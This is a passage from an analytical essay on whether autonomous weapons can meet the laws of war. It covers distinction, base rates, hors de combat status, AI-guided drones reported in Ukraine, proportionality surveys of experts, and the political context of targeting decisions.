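"Tractable" here applies only to identification. Sparrow says that even in a restricted domain, the weapon must detect civilians close to the target, and the attack must be necessary and bring a definite military advantage. He suggests confining the weapon to a "kill box", a marked area where it might be possible to guarantee in advance that destroying any military object would be justified. People would then have made the difficult judgement before launch. One way to create such an area, which Sparrow describes as more controversial, is to warn civilians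 to leave. Some will be too old or ill to go, or will not have heard the warning.

Wood and Sparrow are also talking about different machines. Wood's definition of an autonomous weapon includes close-in weapon systems and homing torpedoes, so he can point to decades of use. Sparrow excludes simple automatic systems and considers only weapons complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what they will attack. A good record for a gun that shoots down missiles is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of a drone that searches a road. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable "in a narrow range of lawful behaviours", and gave the close-in weapon system as her example. She also warned against believing the defence industry's marketing about accuracy.

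### One recogniser on two roads

The restriction matters so much because of base rates, that is, how common military and civilian vehicles are wherever the weapon is searching. Suppose a recogniser catches 95% of military vehicles and mislabels only 1% of civilian ones as military. (The figures are invented.)

Suppose a weapon with recognition software passes over 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles on a road near the front. It correctly flags 95 military vehicles and wrongly flags one civilian vehicle, so about 1% of its alerts are civilian. The same weapon, with the same software and error rates, then goes to a region with 200 civilian vehicles for every military one. Among 100 military and 20,000 civilian vehicles there, it raises 95 correct alerts and 200 false ones, so about 68% of its alerts are civilian.

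If *r* is the number of civilian vehicles for each military one, then

civilian share of alerts = 0.01*r* ÷ (0.01*r* + 0.95).

Half the alerts are for civilian vehicles once *r* reaches 95. To bring the civilian share back down to 1% on the busy road, engineers would have to cut the rate at which civilian vehicles are mislabelled from one in 100 to about one in 21,000. It would be easier to have the weapon fire only after two looks had both indicated a military vehicle. If the looks were independent, the civilian share would then fall to about 2%. But they seldom would be, since a digger that resembles a tank on the first look will probably resemble one on the second.

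The ratio can also change after launch. If 90 of the 100 military vehicles withdraw from the first road, nearly one alert in ten will be for a civilian vehicle, and an officer relying on the old count would not know it. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, who also misidentify targets.

Base rates partly support Wood, because nobody can judge how good a recogniser is at distinction without knowing where it will operate. They also suggest that distinction isn't always straightforward when the objects are easy to recognise. However accurate the classifier is, somebody has to estimate the traffic, keep the estimate current and decide what share of false alerts is acceptable.

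### The wounded and the outmatched

Soldiers who are hors de combat raise a different problem, because they are still the same kind of object as soldiers who may lawfully be attacked. Sparrow imagines an unconscious, gravely wounded soldier separated from his comrades. The soldier is not a lawful target, even though he has had no chance to surrender, but a computer may be unable to distinguish him from one lying in ambush. People can often tell the two apart from the setting and from how they expect people to behave.

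Wood replies that wounds alone do not protect anybody, since a badly hurt soldier who keeps firing remains a lawful target. Wood also relies on the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before shooting, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, so the law requires less of the pilot. The law's requirements for an autonomous weapon's users would similarly depend on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

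This may well be right about the law, but it shows only that an attack can be lawful when nobody has recognised the wounded man. It doesn't settle whether a machine could recognise him. Also, while pilots cannot help being far away, an army chooses which sensors to buy, so if poorer sensors mean lighter duties, the reply gives armies a reason to buy poorer sensors.

Wood has partial answers. A commander with a more discriminating weapon available may be obliged to use it. The protocol also forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. He infers that autonomous weapons arguably need at least minimal means of recognising people who are hors de combat, unless commanders use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike. By that reasoning, an armed drone that stays over a trench and keeps firing needs this ability most, because its sensors will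 soon pick up men it has already wounded.

Sparrow's other example is a warship that has lost its guns, or has a hole in its hull so large that the whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. It threatens nobody, but may look like a working warship on radar or infrared. Wood does not discuss this case, but his remarks on surrender suggest that the crew have not clearly surrendered until they lower their flag or call on an open radio channel, which they can still do. He says in a footnote that enemies who are neither captured nor incapacitated still choose whether to continue fighting, however badly outgunned they are.

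In an earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood took nearly the opposite view. They imagine tanks in the 1991 Gulf War meeting a platoon of Iraqi foot soldiers in empty desert. The Iraqis have rifles but no radio and no means of harming a tank. They are healthy and have not surrendered, but Umbrello and Wood argue that they are hors de combat because they can do nothing to affect the fight. If friendly infantry are walking beside the tanks, the same Iraqis become lawful targets again because they could kill those infantry. Likewise, a company of fighters in the hills might be hors de combat in relation to a drone flying past alone, but not to one escorting a ground team.

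Umbrello and Wood accept that people can reasonably disagree about such cases. They conclude that nobody can reduce hors de combat status to clear categories and program those into a weapon, because the status depends on what each side can do to the other. They want commanders to keep control over a weapon's general targeting behaviour so they can adjust it as the situation changes.

The two articles differ over a sentence in the Red Cross commentary, which extends the protection to any enemy who has no means of defence, even if still carrying a weapon. The earlier article tries to reconcile the sentence with existing practice, while Wood's later article calls its position "arguably incorrect". If the later article is right, a machine has to recognise surrender and incapacity, which are at least partly visible. On the earlier view, it has to compare the powers of everyone present. Someone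 has to resolve this legal dispute, which no sensor can do, before anyone can say how hard the recognition task is.

### Armed civilians and unarmed participants

Where fighters wear no uniform, carrying a weapon is weak evidence that someone is a lawful target. Sparrow points out that men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour. Wood adds that civilians in a failed state may need to be armed.

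Wood proposes that the machine treat every unidentified person as a civilian, as the protocol requires in case of doubt, instead of trying to determine their status. Civilians lose their protection only while they are directly participating in hostilities, so the machine would hold fire until it detected such conduct. Wood suggests that it check whether the person is armed and whether they are using the weapon in a way that makes them a lawful target, for example by pointing it at friendly troops or protected people. He thinks object recognition can handle both checks. He also observes that human soldiers in the same place cannot tell fighters from civilians either, and often have to wait in the same way.

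An advantage of the proposal is that many of the machine's failures would be failures to shoot. But each question is harder than it sounds. Sparrow lists telling a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella among his examples of hard perceptual tasks, and in Wood's own example of a strike on a command centre, the imaginary drone mistakes mops for rifles.

The second question also requires the machine to know whom a person is shooting at and why. A shopkeeper who fires at looters is not taking part in hostilities, because he is not harming either side's military operations. Because civilians regain protection when they stop taking part, the machine may also have to work out whether the man who ran behind a wall with a rifle is the same man who comes out without one, and whether he has stopped fighting.

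Other participants carry no weapon that a camera could detect. Wood lists people who serve as lookouts, call in mortar strikes by mobile phone, take supplies to combat units or lay improvised bombs. These acts can count as direct participation in hostilities, but an observer may see only someone standing, phoning, carrying or digging. Wood recommends that a cautious program treat all these people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence otherwise.

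The law allows that restraint, and it answers the objection that an autonomous weapon must be able to recognise every kind of fighter. But the weapon would ignore a man who calls in mortar fire by phone, and commanders under fire will want to give it more information, such as intercepted calls or an informer's report. The finding that someone is a lawful target would then rest on intelligence about that person, and somebody would have to judge how good the intelligence was. The same applies to members of organised armed groups with a continuous combat role, because attackers may target them at any time, whatever they are doing, but a camera cannot detect their membership.

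Sparrow objects to any design in which the machine refers doubtful cases to a person. If we cannot trust a machine's judgement, he says, we cannot trust it to identify when its judgement is unreliable. Wood's rule partly avoids this problem, because a machine that waits for an aimed weapon does not have to assess every uncertainty about a person's status. But a recogniser can still classify a broom as a rifle with high confidence.

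### Machine recognition in Ukraine

Sparrow's judgement is ten years old, and both sides in Ukraine now put recognition software on cheap drones. In the most common use, a person chooses the target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes "target lock", in which a person identifies a target and marks it for the drone's camera, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in the article that all the systems on the battlefield still have a human in the loop to a significant degree.

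Makers and users claim more for some systems. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian brigade Khartiia said in March that software helps its Bumblebee drones pick out a particular target, lock on to it and complete the attack, with or without a pilot. The drones come from Swift Beat, which belongs to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Ukraine's defence ministry says that another drone, the LITAVR, "identifies the target" and steers itself to impact. Neither statement includes an error rate, and "identifies" could mean either finding a target unaided or tracking one that a person has marked.

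Ukraine's raid on Russian airbases in June 2025, Operation Spider Web, is closer to one of Sparrow's restricted domains. Parked military aircraft on a military airfield are among the easiest targets to recognise in war. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that it hit 41 aircraft. It also said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed themselves on detecting a target. This is the attacker's own account, and it omits how many of the hits depended on recognition.

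The best-documented case of a drone selecting its own target is a Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, explains why Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe no human was steering. The drone was one of about six flying together, which had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so the experts could read its code, which they say showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. They think an operator sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was to pick out something like a propane tank.

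These clues differ in strength. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna might only be following a programmed route. The computer held images of the terrain, but those could be for navigation. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched views of the ground to stored images in the 1980s. The code is the strongest evidence, but the account of it comes from one side in the war. The American reporters saw and photographed computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its product. This independently confirms the hardware, but not what the software did on 6 July. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, these are the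 first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

If the reconstruction is right, the strike illustrates how recognising an object differs from finding a lawful target. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that the software had learned to recognise various civilian targets, including fuel tanks. A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object, although an army's use of it could change that. Perfect recognition of propane tanks would not have protected the people there, because the fault lay in what somebody had told the software to look for. The drone then hit the wall of a neighbouring building, so the strike is little evidence of how accurately the software recognised objects.

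Ukraine is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza reports no known deaths from the tests. Experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* disagree about how far such autonomy already goes. One sees software selecting and recognising targets in practically every video of long-range Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply lines. However, a video may not reveal whether a person marked the target first. Another expert thinks operators will remain necessary even in the medium term, because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error and endanger civilians or its own side. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

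These reports weaken the part of Sparrow's verdict that rested on perception. He called it a formidable challenge to recognise objects from a moving sensor in cluttered surroundings, and armies now attempt this with a computer costing a few hundred dollars. But his verdict on towns rested mainly on the reasoning needed to tell a wounded man from an ambusher or a fighter from a neighbour with a gun, which he thought would take human-level general intelligence. Language models have since made that kind of reasoning seem less remote, but the best did markedly worse when reports conflicted, and the small ones that might fit on a drone did badly throughout. The documented targets in Ukraine are aircraft, vehicles and fuel tanks, so they do not test his verdict on people. Even for vehicles, an army would need to know how often its recogniser mislabels civilian ones and how many civilian vehicles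 are on the road, and Meduza's account gives neither figure for either side.

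## Can civilian deaths be weighed against military advantage by calculation?

Suppose the recogniser has correctly identified the vehicle beside the village as an enemy tank, and two villagers are standing next to it. Under the rule of proportionality, someone still has to decide whether two deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying one tank.

An attacker reaches that decision in four steps:

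1. Estimate the harm to civilians.
2. Estimate the military advantage.
3. Look for a less harmful way to gain the same advantage.
4. Decide whether the harm that remains is excessive.

Estimating the harm is mostly prediction, and software can model a blast and count the houses within reach faster than any officer. But it also requires value judgements. The First Additional Protocol counts deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects together, so whoever adds them up has to decide how a lost leg or a ruined house compares with a death. A commander might also accept a strike that is certain to kill three people but refuse one with a one-in-ten chance of killing thirty, although the expected toll is the same.

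Military advantage is partly a prediction too. Boogaard (2019), in *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity*, treats an attack's probability of success as a third component of the rule, alongside harm and advantage. If an enemy general has only an even chance of being in a building, bombing it has a lower expected military advantage than if he were certainly there, but it endangers the neighbours just as much.

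Planners also have to decide how much success would be worth. In 1945 the Allies needed at least one intact bridge over the Rhine to advance quickly into Germany. Wood suggests in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that so much depended on the bridge at Remagen that the Allies could have been justified in using less precise weapons there. The bridge's value came from the plan of the campaign, so a machine could not have judged it just by recognising the bridge on camera.

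Planners look for a less harmful option by repeating these predictions for a different weapon, a different hour or an attack with a warning. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) describes the Israeli practice of "roof knocking", in which forces drop a small, loud explosive on a roof and wait between 15 minutes and an hour for people to leave before the main strike. Fighters can leave too, so somebody has to judge how much military advantage to give up to protect the residents.

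The last step is a judgement of value. A programmer could write it as

expected civilian harm ≤ *k* × expected military advantage

where *k* is the amount of civilian harm that is acceptable for one unit of advantage. The trouble is that nobody has defined a unit of military advantage or agreed on a value for *k*. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, calls the missing number a coefficient in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he says. Better sensors would improve the two estimates, but no sensor can measure *k*.

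### What armed forces already calculate

Armed forces routinely carry out the first step, which they call collateral damage estimation. Planners work out how far a weapon's blast and fragments will reach, find the civilian buildings within that area, and use each building's function and the time of day to estimate how many people will be inside. If the estimate is too high, they can recalculate with a smaller munition, a different angle or a later hour.

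Computers are well suited to much of this work, but the result depends on the assumptions behind it. A table that assumes schools are empty at night will badly undercount civilians when families are sheltering in them.

Commanders also use these estimates to check whether a strike exceeds the civilian casualty threshold and so needs a higher authority's permission. Suppose the threshold is ten. If planners expect a strike on a single supply lorry to kill nine civilians, it needs no special permission, although nine deaths may well be excessive for a lorry. If they expect a strike on the enemy's main headquarters to kill twelve, it has to go to a more senior officer, who may lawfully approve it. An army that programmed a weapon to fire whenever the estimate was below ten would be deciding whether to strike by a rule that only determines who must approve the strike.

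Some cases are clear without a formula. A Chatham House report by Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, quoted in Just Security, takes an example from military manuals: a lone fuel tanker is parked in a crowded city, and the harm from bombing it there would clearly be excessive. The report says that in other situations the expected harm is evidently not excessive. A programmer could encode some of these clear cases.

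Other cases remain disputed even after people know roughly how many died. In autumn 2023, an Israeli attack on a suspected Hamas leader in a tunnel beside the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza killed some 50 civilians, according to New Hampshire Public Radio. The UN human rights office said it had "serious concerns that these are disproportionate attacks" that could amount to war crimes. Part of such a dispute is factual, because an attack's legality depends on the harm its planners should have expected, not on the eventual toll. But people who agreed that the planners should have expected 50 deaths could still disagree about whether killing one commander justified them.

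### A command centre, a bomb and a drone

In Wood's example, an enemy command centre stands in a city. Most of the people inside are military, but five to ten are usually civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. An office building next door has a few dozen workers during office hours. Wood supposes that the centre is important enough for up to 20 civilian deaths to be proportionate.

The attacker has a precision-guided bomb and a small armed drone. The bomb would kill everyone in the building and pose a small risk to the office workers. The drone recognises combat dress with high reliability and weapons with medium reliability. Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier inside, along with three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

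| | Bomb | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed | All | All |
| Civilians killed inside | 5 to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Risk to the office next door | Small | None expected |
| Within the assumed limit of 20? | Yes | Yes |

Both weapons satisfy proportionality, but the duty of precautions also requires the attacker to choose the one that will harm civilians less. Wood concludes that the law requires the attacker to use the drone unless the army needs it intact for a later mission.

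If the drone brings the same advantage as the bomb and kills fewer civilians, it is the better choice whether *k* is 20 or any other number, and a machine could make that comparison. But the bomb also destroys the building and its communications equipment, which the drone leaves intact. If new staff could be working there the morning after a drone strike, the attacker has to weigh the bomb's larger advantage against the additional deaths, so the choice depends on *k*.

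The figure of 20 does determine whether anyone may attack. With a limit of seven, the bomb would be acceptable only on a day when few civilians were inside. With a limit of four, the attacker could not use the bomb and would be unsure whether he could use the drone. With a limit of two, he could use neither. Wood does not derive the 20 from anything. He says in a footnote that his numbers are "purely illustrative" and that attaching precise values to harms and gains is notoriously contentious, although military lawyers have to make some rough evaluation. His argument is about how to choose between weapons once someone has set the limit, so we learn little from the example about whether a machine could set it.

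### Are the drone's mistakes collateral damage?

One objection to the drone is that it aims at the civilians it kills. The bomb kills a cleaner because she is near soldiers, whereas the drone kills her because its software has classified her as a fighter. The rule of distinction forbids making civilians the object of attack, however few they are. If the drone's mistakes break this rule, it does not matter that it kills three to five civilians rather than 20. The attacker may weigh these deaths against military advantage only if they count as incidental harm.

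Wood replies that the principle of distinction governs attacks and the people who launch them, not weapons. The operator directs the drone at the command centre, which is a lawful target, and has the same intention as if he had bombed it. The drone's limited ability to tell people apart can't make its use unlawful, because a bomb can't tell them apart at all. When the drone later shoots the cleaner, no human chooses to attack her, and Wood denies that the drone can attack anyone. On his view, it only executes a process, as a guided missile does.

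Wood acknowledges that some scholars and, by his account, the International Criminal Court would say that even the bomb breaches the principle of distinction, because the attacker cannot destroy the centre without killing the civilians inside. He rejects this view because it would let an army protect any military target by putting hostages in it.

Wood's reply is a good answer to the claim that the drone is worse than the bomb. It would be strange if the law ranked a weapon that kills all the cleaners above one that kills some of them. But his example favours the drone, because everyone it shoots by mistake would also have died in a lawful bombing.

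Suppose instead that 60 civilians work in the building, and that the drone will misidentify 15 of them as fighters and kill them. Bombing the building is now unlawful, since it would kill three times the permitted number of civilians. The drone attack is still within the limit, so Wood's reasoning seems to allow it. But no lawful bombing would have killed those 15 people. They die because an army used a weapon that it knew would misidentify them as fighters.

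The protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their objectives are not civilians. Because the drone selects people inside the building one at a time, that duty seems to apply to each of them as well as to the building, even if someone could call their deaths incidental to an attack on the building.

Wood's example also contains a less harmful option that he does not consider. His drone finds all the soldiers by their combat dress, and the mistakes he describes come from its weapon recognition. If the operator can switch off weapon recognition, the drone would probably still kill every soldier in uniform and spare the woman with the mop. The duty of precautions would then seem to require the operator to switch it off, unless he expects armed fighters in civilian clothes. A program that compared only the two weapons on its list would leave out this option.

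### Asking experts for the number

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and his colleagues had hoped experts could supply the missing coefficient. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

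*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) gives a detailed account of the experiment in Hebrew. All participants read about the same imaginary war, in which a country is defending itself against an unjustified invasion. Its army can attack either of two targets near a densely populated area. One is the enemy's general headquarters, which has considerable strategic value, and the other is a fairly small air base, one of three that the enemy uses. The researchers told participants that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so that their answers would concern only the final comparison.

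Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who said it was could then call the attack permissible only if it killed no civilians, permissible almost however many civilians it killed, or permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to name. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The table gives the median of the numbers named, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

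| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

In the middle half of the answers, the highest number of deaths the experts allowed was between five and ten times the lowest. At least three quarters of the academics and officers who named a number for the headquarters would have accepted more than Wood's 20, though they were asked about a different headquarters in a different war.

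The experts did better in other respects. They mostly avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, while the public's answers did not reliably differ between the targets. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), an earlier experiment, also found that 331 legal experts responded to relevant facts when judging targeted killings. So experts seem to understand what should raise or lower the number of acceptable civilian deaths, but they disagree about what that number is.

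Neither professional background nor combat experience explained the disagreement. Nationality explained some of it. American academics and officers tended to name higher numbers than those from other countries, and they disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues had suggested a practical test of agreement, in which the middle half of the answers should span a range no wider than the median answer. No national group met this standard. Non-American academics judging the headquarters came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median. For American officers judging the same target, the range was 5.43 times the median.

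The ranges describe only a minority of each group, because just 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters. The participants also answered alone, from a short description, whereas a commander would normally have intelligence staff and a legal adviser. Discussion might bring their answers closer together. Still, if officers can read the same page and give answers as far apart as 30 and 200, more precise estimates of the blast will not make them agree.

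### What follows from the disagreement?

On one reading, the question has no mechanical answer to automate. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor commenting on the experiment in the same Hebrew publication, suggests three sources of disagreement: the vagueness of the rule, different estimates of the military advantage, and conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians. States could make the rule more precise, and better information could bring the estimates closer together. But one person may oppose almost any killing of civilians while another would accept it whenever the advantage was large enough, without either making a factual mistake.

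An engineer who tried to learn *k* from the experts' answers would therefore have to decide whose answers to use and how to combine them. For the headquarters, the officers' median was 50, but a few very large answers raised the average to 11,448. A weapon trained to match the average would allow more than 200 times as many deaths as one trained to match the median. The engineer couldn't easily learn *k* from real decisions either, because states generally keep their proportionality assessments classified.

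The disagreement could also be read as a reason to use machines. Whether a family lives or dies should not depend on which officer is on duty, or on whether he trained in America or Israel. The experiment also found weak evidence that the order in which academics read about the two targets affected their answers, and a program could easily ignore the order. MacIntosh argues for automating the law because officials apply it unevenly, which seems to fit this experiment well. The officers all read the same descriptions, so a defender of human discretion cannot reply that they had different information.

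Another advantage of a fixed value of *k* is that people could examine it. Lawyers could ask what it implied for a lorry, an air base and a headquarters, and argue for a lower one. As a check, Kremnitzer proposes asking how many of our own civilians' deaths we would accept if the enemy attacked a similar target on our side. An army could use that answer to set *k*, and the program would then apply it even when officers were angry or frightened.

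But this is mainly an argument for consistency, and an army could get much of that by giving its officers the same number. People have to choose the number whether it goes into a manual or a program, and choosing it is the difficult part of the decision. If they set it too high, every copy of the weapon will kill too many people. Uneven judgement also causes wrongful deaths, but a strict officer may refuse an attack that a permissive one would have approved.

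Amichai Cohen, an international lawyer who also comments on the experiment, doubts that the rule was ever supposed to yield an exact number. He thinks its main purpose is to make armies take care. In his view, a commander has to gather the intelligence that a reasonable commander would gather, plan the attack to reduce harm, warn civilians unless that would undermine the operation, and investigate afterwards if civilians were hurt. Whoever in the force knows most about the attack's likely effect on civilians should make the decision. Cohen says the few people whom international criminal courts have convicted of breaching proportionality had failed to take all the available precautions. He says no court has convicted anyone just because the number of deaths was excessive.

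Machines could help with several of these duties, for instance by tracking how many people are in a building or by keeping a record for investigators. But an account based on care still requires the final comparison, because an army might take every precaution and still expect to kill 200 people to destroy one lorry. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article about the experiment, also expresses doubt that experts can give commanders practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with good character. This approach would suit training officers better than programming weapons.

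Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman do not conclude from their results that states should abandon the rule. They say that experts can reliably recognise attacks in which the expected harm is plainly excessive, and they suggest that the protocol's drafters may have had only such cases in mind. For doubtful cases, they consider a policy of holding back, but they note that this has moral drawbacks too, since an enemy who escapes attack may go on to kill other civilians. They think a country might accept those drawbacks in a limited conflict but not when its existence is at stake.

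An engineer could build a version of this policy into a weapon that would reject attacks above one limit, carry out attacks below another, much lower limit, and refer everything in between to a person. People would still have to set both limits for each kind of target, but they could choose values that nearly all experts accepted. But most attacks fall in between, according to Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman. In a city, the weapon would constantly have to refer decisions to a person. It could act alone much more often against a submarine in the open ocean, where the expected number of civilian deaths is usually close to zero and the value of *k* hardly matters.

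## Does the politics of a war enter into each decision to kill?

Critics say that every decision to kill in war involves political questions, and that the decision only seems simple when people leave them out. A submarine in the open ocean seems to be the best case for the argument that such decisions are simple enough to delegate, because a weapon can recognise it and no civilians are nearby. Even then, somebody has to know whose submarine it is, whether the two countries are still at war, and whether sinking it would help to end the war or draw in another country.

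The critics can appeal to Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic era. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Carl von Clausewitz Archive* quotes his best-known claim, that war is "a real political instrument" which continues political dealings by other means. In *On War*, he adds that what an army has to achieve varies as much as the political object behind it. He allows that in the "pure conception of War" the political object lies outside war. Defenders of the argument from simplicity seem to imagine something like this pure conception, with two known forces each trying to destroy the other.

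Still, Clausewitz's claim is about war as a whole. Taxes also serve political purposes, but a clerk can work out what somebody owes without thinking about those purposes. The critics therefore have to explain how politics affects a single shot. It might determine who is an enemy or what a target is worth, or it might make the killing an act of a whole community.

### Enemies, targets and communities

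Sparrow writes that whether someone is a combatant is often a matter "of political context". He mentions foreign warships passing through the enemy's territorial waters, and neutral troops or peacekeepers who are in the same area as lawful targets. Their equipment may look just like the enemy's. In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina both had Type 42 destroyers, so a weapon that recognised only the type of ship could not have told the two sides apart.

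Sparrow concludes that it will be extremely difficult to program robots to make such distinctions. This seems too pessimistic for some of his examples. A country becomes neutral through politics, but an officer can record its neutrality in a list, along with the positions of peacekeepers and the radio identities of foreign ships. The weapon does not need to understand why the country stayed out of the war. Programming the distinction is much harder when the political fact is disputed, for instance when one faction of a militia rejects a truce that the rest have signed, or a neighbouring government denies that the troops crossing the border are its own. Someone then has to decide whom to treat as an enemy, and that decision may widen the war.

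In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), Heather Roff considers decisions made higher in the chain of command. She observes that the debate has mostly been about whether machines could spare civilians, and has neglected how armed forces generate their military objectives. She argues that creating a target list is "inherently strategic", and that a machine that took over this job would undermine existing structures of command and control and leave the people in them with nothing to do.

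A target's value depends on the plan of the campaign, as it did for the bridge at Remagen, and the plan depends on the war's political aims. An enemy general may be a lawful target throughout the war, but he may also be the only person who can order his troops to stop fighting. Killing him may help if the government wants to overthrow the enemy, but if it wants a settlement, his death may delay one by months.

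However, Roff's argument does not apply equally to all autonomous weapons. A machine makes strategy when it draws up the target list, but not when somebody sends it to destroy one bridge on that list.

The critics' remaining argument is that war is a collective act. Schieman says in *The Soldier's Share* that people who kill in war act for the ends of a political community, not their own. Killing for private ends is murder, even in a war zone. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who left his post with three others to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister.

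Schieman argues that soldiers share responsibility with the commanders who direct them, because they act for ends that others have set. He thinks the same arrangement can cover an autonomous weapon, which he regards as a tool, so killing on a community's behalf need not be done by one of its members. Even Green's superiors bore some blame for crimes they never ordered, because they kept him on duty despite clear warnings that he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. If Schieman is right, a killing gets its political character from the people who authorise it, and whoever or whatever carries it out need not have any political purpose.

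### Lawful strikes that commanders forbade

Those who authorise killing pass policy down to soldiers through rules of engagement and similar orders. In May 2009, American aircraft bombed the Afghan village of Garani during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, found the strikes lawful. But it recommended that forces treat avoiding civilian casualties as "a fundamental aspect of mission success" when there is no direct or imminent threat.

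General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan that June and soon issued a tactical directive for use alongside the rules of engagement. It told commanders to limit air support against residential compounds, which they could bomb only under very limited conditions. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the goal was to reserve close air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun.

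McChrystal's reasons were political as well as humanitarian. The U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* quotes his warning against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by alienating the people. Defense Update quotes him as calling the population's support "the ultimate objective of every action we take".

A platoon in Afghanistan might have had Taliban fighters in view in a house and a lawful, proportionate air strike available, but still have had orders not to call it in because the coalition needed the villagers' support. In a war to destroy an enemy army, the same strike might have gone ahead under the same law.

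The directive also bears on a dispute about autonomous weapons. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) describes Roff's argument that using them would make peace harder to reach, since American drones had already bred animosity and helped terrorist groups recruit. Phillips replies that any imbalance of strength breeds resentment, and that a side with a just cause need not care so much what its opponent thinks. But McChrystal was worried about what the villagers thought, and their opinion mattered to the coalition regardless of the Taliban's.

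### Deciding in advance

A defender of autonomous weapons can also use the Afghan case. A general worked out the policy for Afghanistan and turned it into a restriction on bombing houses. Sergeants were not expected to work out the policy themselves. Leaders could do the same for a machine by making the political judgement beforehand and passing it down as permitted targets, a marked area and a time limit. This is the best reply to the objection from politics. It also suggests an advantage for machines. Few people want soldiers to pursue their own foreign policy, and a weapon that never departs from its orders might suit civilian control of the armed forces well.

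A machine could easily follow parts of McChrystal's directive. With a good map, a drone could obey a ban on striking residential compounds. The exception for troops about to be overrun requires a judgement about the battle, but the troops could make that judgement and call the drone. It would be much harder to program a machine to treat popular support as the objective of every action, because that instruction also covers situations for which nobody has written a rule.

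The directive that replaced McChrystal's in August 2010 acknowledged this problem. The text published by CENTCOM states that "Strategic and operational commanders cannot anticipate every engagement" and tells tactical commanders to follow the directive's intent as well as its letter.

Suppose a drone's orders let it destroy any pickup truck with a mounted machine gun, and it finds one outside a meeting where a local militia is agreeing to change sides. The strike would respect every restriction, but it might end the agreement and lose control of the area. A sergeant who knew about the meeting and understood what the commander intended would hold fire. One who did not know about it would probably make the same mistake. Soldiers have the advantage of being able to use such information, but they will not always have it.

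### When the facts change after launch

Orders can also go out of date. Suppose a navy sends an unmanned submarine to sink enemy warships in a marked stretch of sea for 48 hours. After 20 hours, the two governments agree to a ceasefire. The submarine then finds an enemy warship of the right type, in the right area and within the time limit, so it sinks the ship and the war starts again.

A recall order would prevent this if it arrived. But Sparrow points out that submarines have to stay out of radio contact before and during combat to avoid detection, which is one of the military reasons for making unmanned ones autonomous. So although targets are relatively easy to recognise and civilians are few in undersea combat, it is especially hard to recall a weapon there once the war is over.

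Human forces have the same problem. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. But people can sometimes notice that something has changed. A submarine's crew might wonder why an enemy warship was sailing with all its lights on, and delay the attack until they could ask. A designer could program the weapon to hold fire on brightly lit ships, but only if the designer had anticipated that situation.

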